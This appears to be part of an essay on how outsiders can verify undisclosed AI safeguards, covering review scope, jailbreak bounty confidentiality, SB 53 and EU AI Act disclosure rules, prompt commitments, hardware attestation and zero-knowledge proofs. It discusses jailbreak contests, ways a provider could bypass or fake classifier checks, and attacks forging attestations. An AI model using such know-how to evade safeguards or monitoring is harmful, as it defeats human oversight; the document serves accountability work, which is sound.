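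Finally, a review needs a stated scope. OpenAI set the dates covered by the Hugging Face investigation and excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of its own infrastructure, and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR disclosed these limits at the start. It had planned two days on site, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, the second time to provide a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. Without these details, a reader might assume that METR had examined the whole affair.

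Each reviewer is also another place from which secrets can leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Kerckhoffs would have expected this kind of trouble as more people hold a secret, so a company has some reason to limit access to a small team.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, raised a deeper objection. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argued that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. Companies rarely make structured claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Her objection applies strongly to the November assessment, in which experts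 interpreted ambiguous evidence that the public could not see. It applies less to narrow questions with clear answers, such as whether a particular classifier examines every request.

### What testers and employees may say

Bug bounties often come with confidentiality terms. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get GPT-5 to answer all ten of its biology questions. A nondisclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. There is good reason to keep a working biology jailbreak confidential. But an agreement this broad also stops participants from saying that they succeeded, so outsiders can't learn from them whether anyone did.

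A narrower confidentiality agreement could cover only the method and any dangerous answers, and let participants say whether they broke the safeguard, how long it took and whether the company repaired it. An attacker would learn little from this, and outsiders would not have to rely on the company to announce its own failures. Anthropic published the number of successful participants after its February 2025 contest, but under a broad agreement only the company can decide whether to release that information.

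Employees who talk to reviewers face a similar problem. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak said he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further details.

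Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from the public statements. A company needs to be able to fire someone who passes real secrets to an evaluator without permission, but it could misuse the same rule against someone who gives an evaluator an awkward answer. Either way, employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less, which is what the three researchers feared. METR's 2025 review relied on volunteers for interviews and held only one. Before a review begins, the company and the reviewer could agree in writing on what staff may discuss and name someone staff can ask about doubtful cases.

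### What California lets companies redact

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

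Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

SB 53's redaction rule resembles what Anthropic did voluntarily in 2025, except that Anthropic also used an outside reviewer. The law does not require anyone outside the company to check whether its reasons for redacting are accurate or whether the redacted material would change a reader's conclusions. An earlier draft required independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement. Companies must keep the unredacted material for five years, so after an accident investigators could compare what the company knew with what it published.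 The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 also protects certain employees who report a serious danger, but only if they tell particular people, such as the attorney general, federal authorities or someone within the company who has the power to investigate. Private evaluators like METR are not on the list. An employee who wants legal protection therefore has more reason to go to the government than to a reviewer the company invited.

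### What the EU's AI Office receives

The European Union separates what a regulator sees from what the public sees. Companies can use its voluntary code of practice to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. Those that sign the code's safety chapter give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. They also give the office a report on each model that presents systemic risk, normally by the time they release the model, and may redact that report only where national security law requires it.

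The public receives much less. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and model reports only if and as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. A company could therefore comply fully while telling outsiders only in general terms that its classifiers exist.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents and request access to a model through an API or to its source code. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

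These powers deal with one weakness of METR's position, because a regulator can act without an invitation. They do less for public confidence, because the Commission has to protect trade secrets it obtains and so might examine a classifier thoroughly but publish only a brief conclusion. A reader would then need to know the same things as with a METR review, including what the examiners tested and when.

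### Committing to a hidden prompt

Some facts do not require trust in a reviewer. A company can prove that it has not rewritten a secret document by publishing a cryptographic commitment to it. Let P be a system prompt and r a random number of 256 bits. The company publishes

c = H(r ‖ P),

where ‖ means joining the two together and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a string of 256 bits. Later it gives r and P to an evaluator, who repeats the calculation and checks that the result is c. Changing one comma in the prompt would produce a completely different result. To find two texts with the same hash, the company would need roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is far beyond any computer.

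The random number r makes short secrets hard to guess. If a company committed to a threshold between 0.00 and 1.00 without r, anyone could hash all 101 possible values and see which one matched. With r, they would also have to guess a 256-bit number.

A company can also prove later that one rule was on its list while keeping the others secret. It hashes each rule with a separate random number, hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing and hashing until a single hash remains, which it publishes. For 1,024 rules this takes ten rounds, so the proof consists of the rule, its random number and ten other hashes.

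All of this takes very little computation, since an ordinary laptop can hash a long prompt in well under a second. The weakness is that the company chooses what to commit to. It could commit to ten different prompts and later open whichever looked best, so it should publish a single numbered series with one entry for each change. It could also leave something out. For example, a commitment covering only xAI's published prompts would have missed the instructions behind Grok's "MechaHitler" posts.

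A commitment proves that a text existed by a certain date, but not that the company's servers use the text or that the model obeys it. It becomes more useful when an evaluator links test results to it, for example by reporting that testers spent 40 hours attacking the configuration with commitment c. The company then can't quietly present another configuration as the one the evaluator tested.

### Attestation by secure hardware

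To show that a particular program is running, a company can use attestation. Some processors and AI chips can run software in a protected area that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The process has five main steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the protected software starts, the chip calculates a hash of it, called a measurement.
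3. A user's device sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs the measurement, the random number and a public encryption key that belongs to the protected software.
5. The device checks the signature, compares the measurement with an approved value, and encrypts the user's message so that only the approved software can read it.

The random number stops the company from replaying an old signature, and the encryption key stops it from passing the attestation check with one program and then sending the message to another.

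Someone must know what software the approved measurement identifies. Apple publishes the software for Private Cloud Compute, which handles some AI requests from its devices, so that researchers can inspect it. A device sends requests only to servers that can prove they run a version listed in Apple's public log. A company with a secret classifier could instead have an evaluator inspect the code, confirm that it scores every request before an answer leaves the protected area, and publish the approved measurement. The public would have to trust the evaluator once for each version, and devices could then check every connection.

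Running a model in a chip's protected mode slows it fairly little. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues tested language models on Nvidia's H100 chip in 2024 and found that this mode reduced performance by less than 7 percent for most typical queries, and hardly at all for the largest model they tried, with 70 billion parameters. Frontier models are probably larger and run on many chips at once, so the links between chips need protection too.

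The security is more doubtful, because the company being checked usually has physical control of the machines or can arrange it. "TEE.fail", a 2025 paper, describes a device built for less than $1,000 that sits between a processor and its memory. The device made it possible to extract signing keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD systems, which would let an operator forge attestations. Chip manufacturers generally leave such physical attacks out of their threat models. Attestation therefore protects well against an employee who changes a configuration without permission, as happened at xAI, but much less against a company determined to cheat.

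Attestation can also miss traffic that never reaches the attested server, because the signature covers only one connection and does not rule out other routes to the model. A provider might run the classifier faithfully for the public and offer the same model elsewhere without it, as Anthropic openly does with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Even perfect attestation would prove only that the approved classifier is running, and that classifier might miss half of all jailbreaks. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Christoph Schnabl and colleagues took a step toward testing how well safeguards work. Their prototype ran safety benchmarks on Llama 3.1 inside protected hardware, so that the developer could keep the model secret and the auditor the questions, while outsiders could check that the score came from that model and that test. The hardware will still certify a meaningless score if the test is too easy.

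### Zero-knowledge proofs about a hidden model

A zero-knowledge proof can establish that a statement is true without revealing the secret that makes it true, and it does not depend on a chip manufacturer. Suppose a company publishes a commitment C to a classifier's weights W. When the classifier examines an exchange x and returns the decision y, the company proves that it knows weights that match C and satisfy

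f(W, x) = y,

where f is the classifier's calculation. Anyone can check the proof, but nobody learns the weights.

Such proofs are practical because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose someone claims that A × B = D, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes 4,096³, or about 69 billion, small multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers v and test whether

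A(Bv) = Dv.

That takes 3 × 4,096², or about 50 million, multiplications. If D is wrong, the test will almost certainly fail, as long as the checker draws v from a large enough range after the other party has fixed D. Zero-knowledge systems run related tests on committed numbers, so the checker never sees the matrices. Steps other than simple multiplication need extra techniques, and the prover usually has to round the model's numbers to a fixed precision first.

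Producing a proof takes far more work than checking it. In *zkLLM* (2024), one of the largest published demonstrations, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang proved a complete pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. The proof was less than 200 kilobytes. Without a proof, the same pass takes around a second or less. At 15 minutes each, proving 10 million classifier decisions a day would keep about 104,000 machines running around the clock.

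A company could prove a random sample instead. It would first commit to a log of all its exchanges and decisions, and an outsider would then choose which entries it must prove. If the company had skipped the classifier on 1 percent of them, 300 random checks would catch it with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

At 15 minutes per proof, 300 proofs would take 75 hours on one machine, which any large AI company could afford. Catching a company that skips one exchange in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checks, or 7,500 hours. Users would also need receipts to confirm that the company had not left their exchanges out of the log.

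The safeguard that takes the least compute to run may take the most to prove. Anthropic's probe does a simple calculation on the main model's activations, and proving that calculation alone would be quick. But the company could feed the probe harmless-looking numbers, so it would also have to prove that the activations came from the main model as it handled the request. A separate classifier avoids this second proof because it reads only text, and it can be much smaller than the main model.

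Tobin South and colleagues showed in 2024 that a developer can also use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a hidden model with fixed weights achieved a stated score on a public set of questions. For a safeguard, the questions would be jailbreak attempts. The developer should commit to the weights before seeing the attempts, because otherwise it could train the classifier on the test. Even then, the proof would cover only those attempts. Attacks by informed testers would still provide the strongest evidence that a hidden classifier works. A commitment could identify the version the testers attacked, and attestation or sampled proofs could show that the company was still using it.
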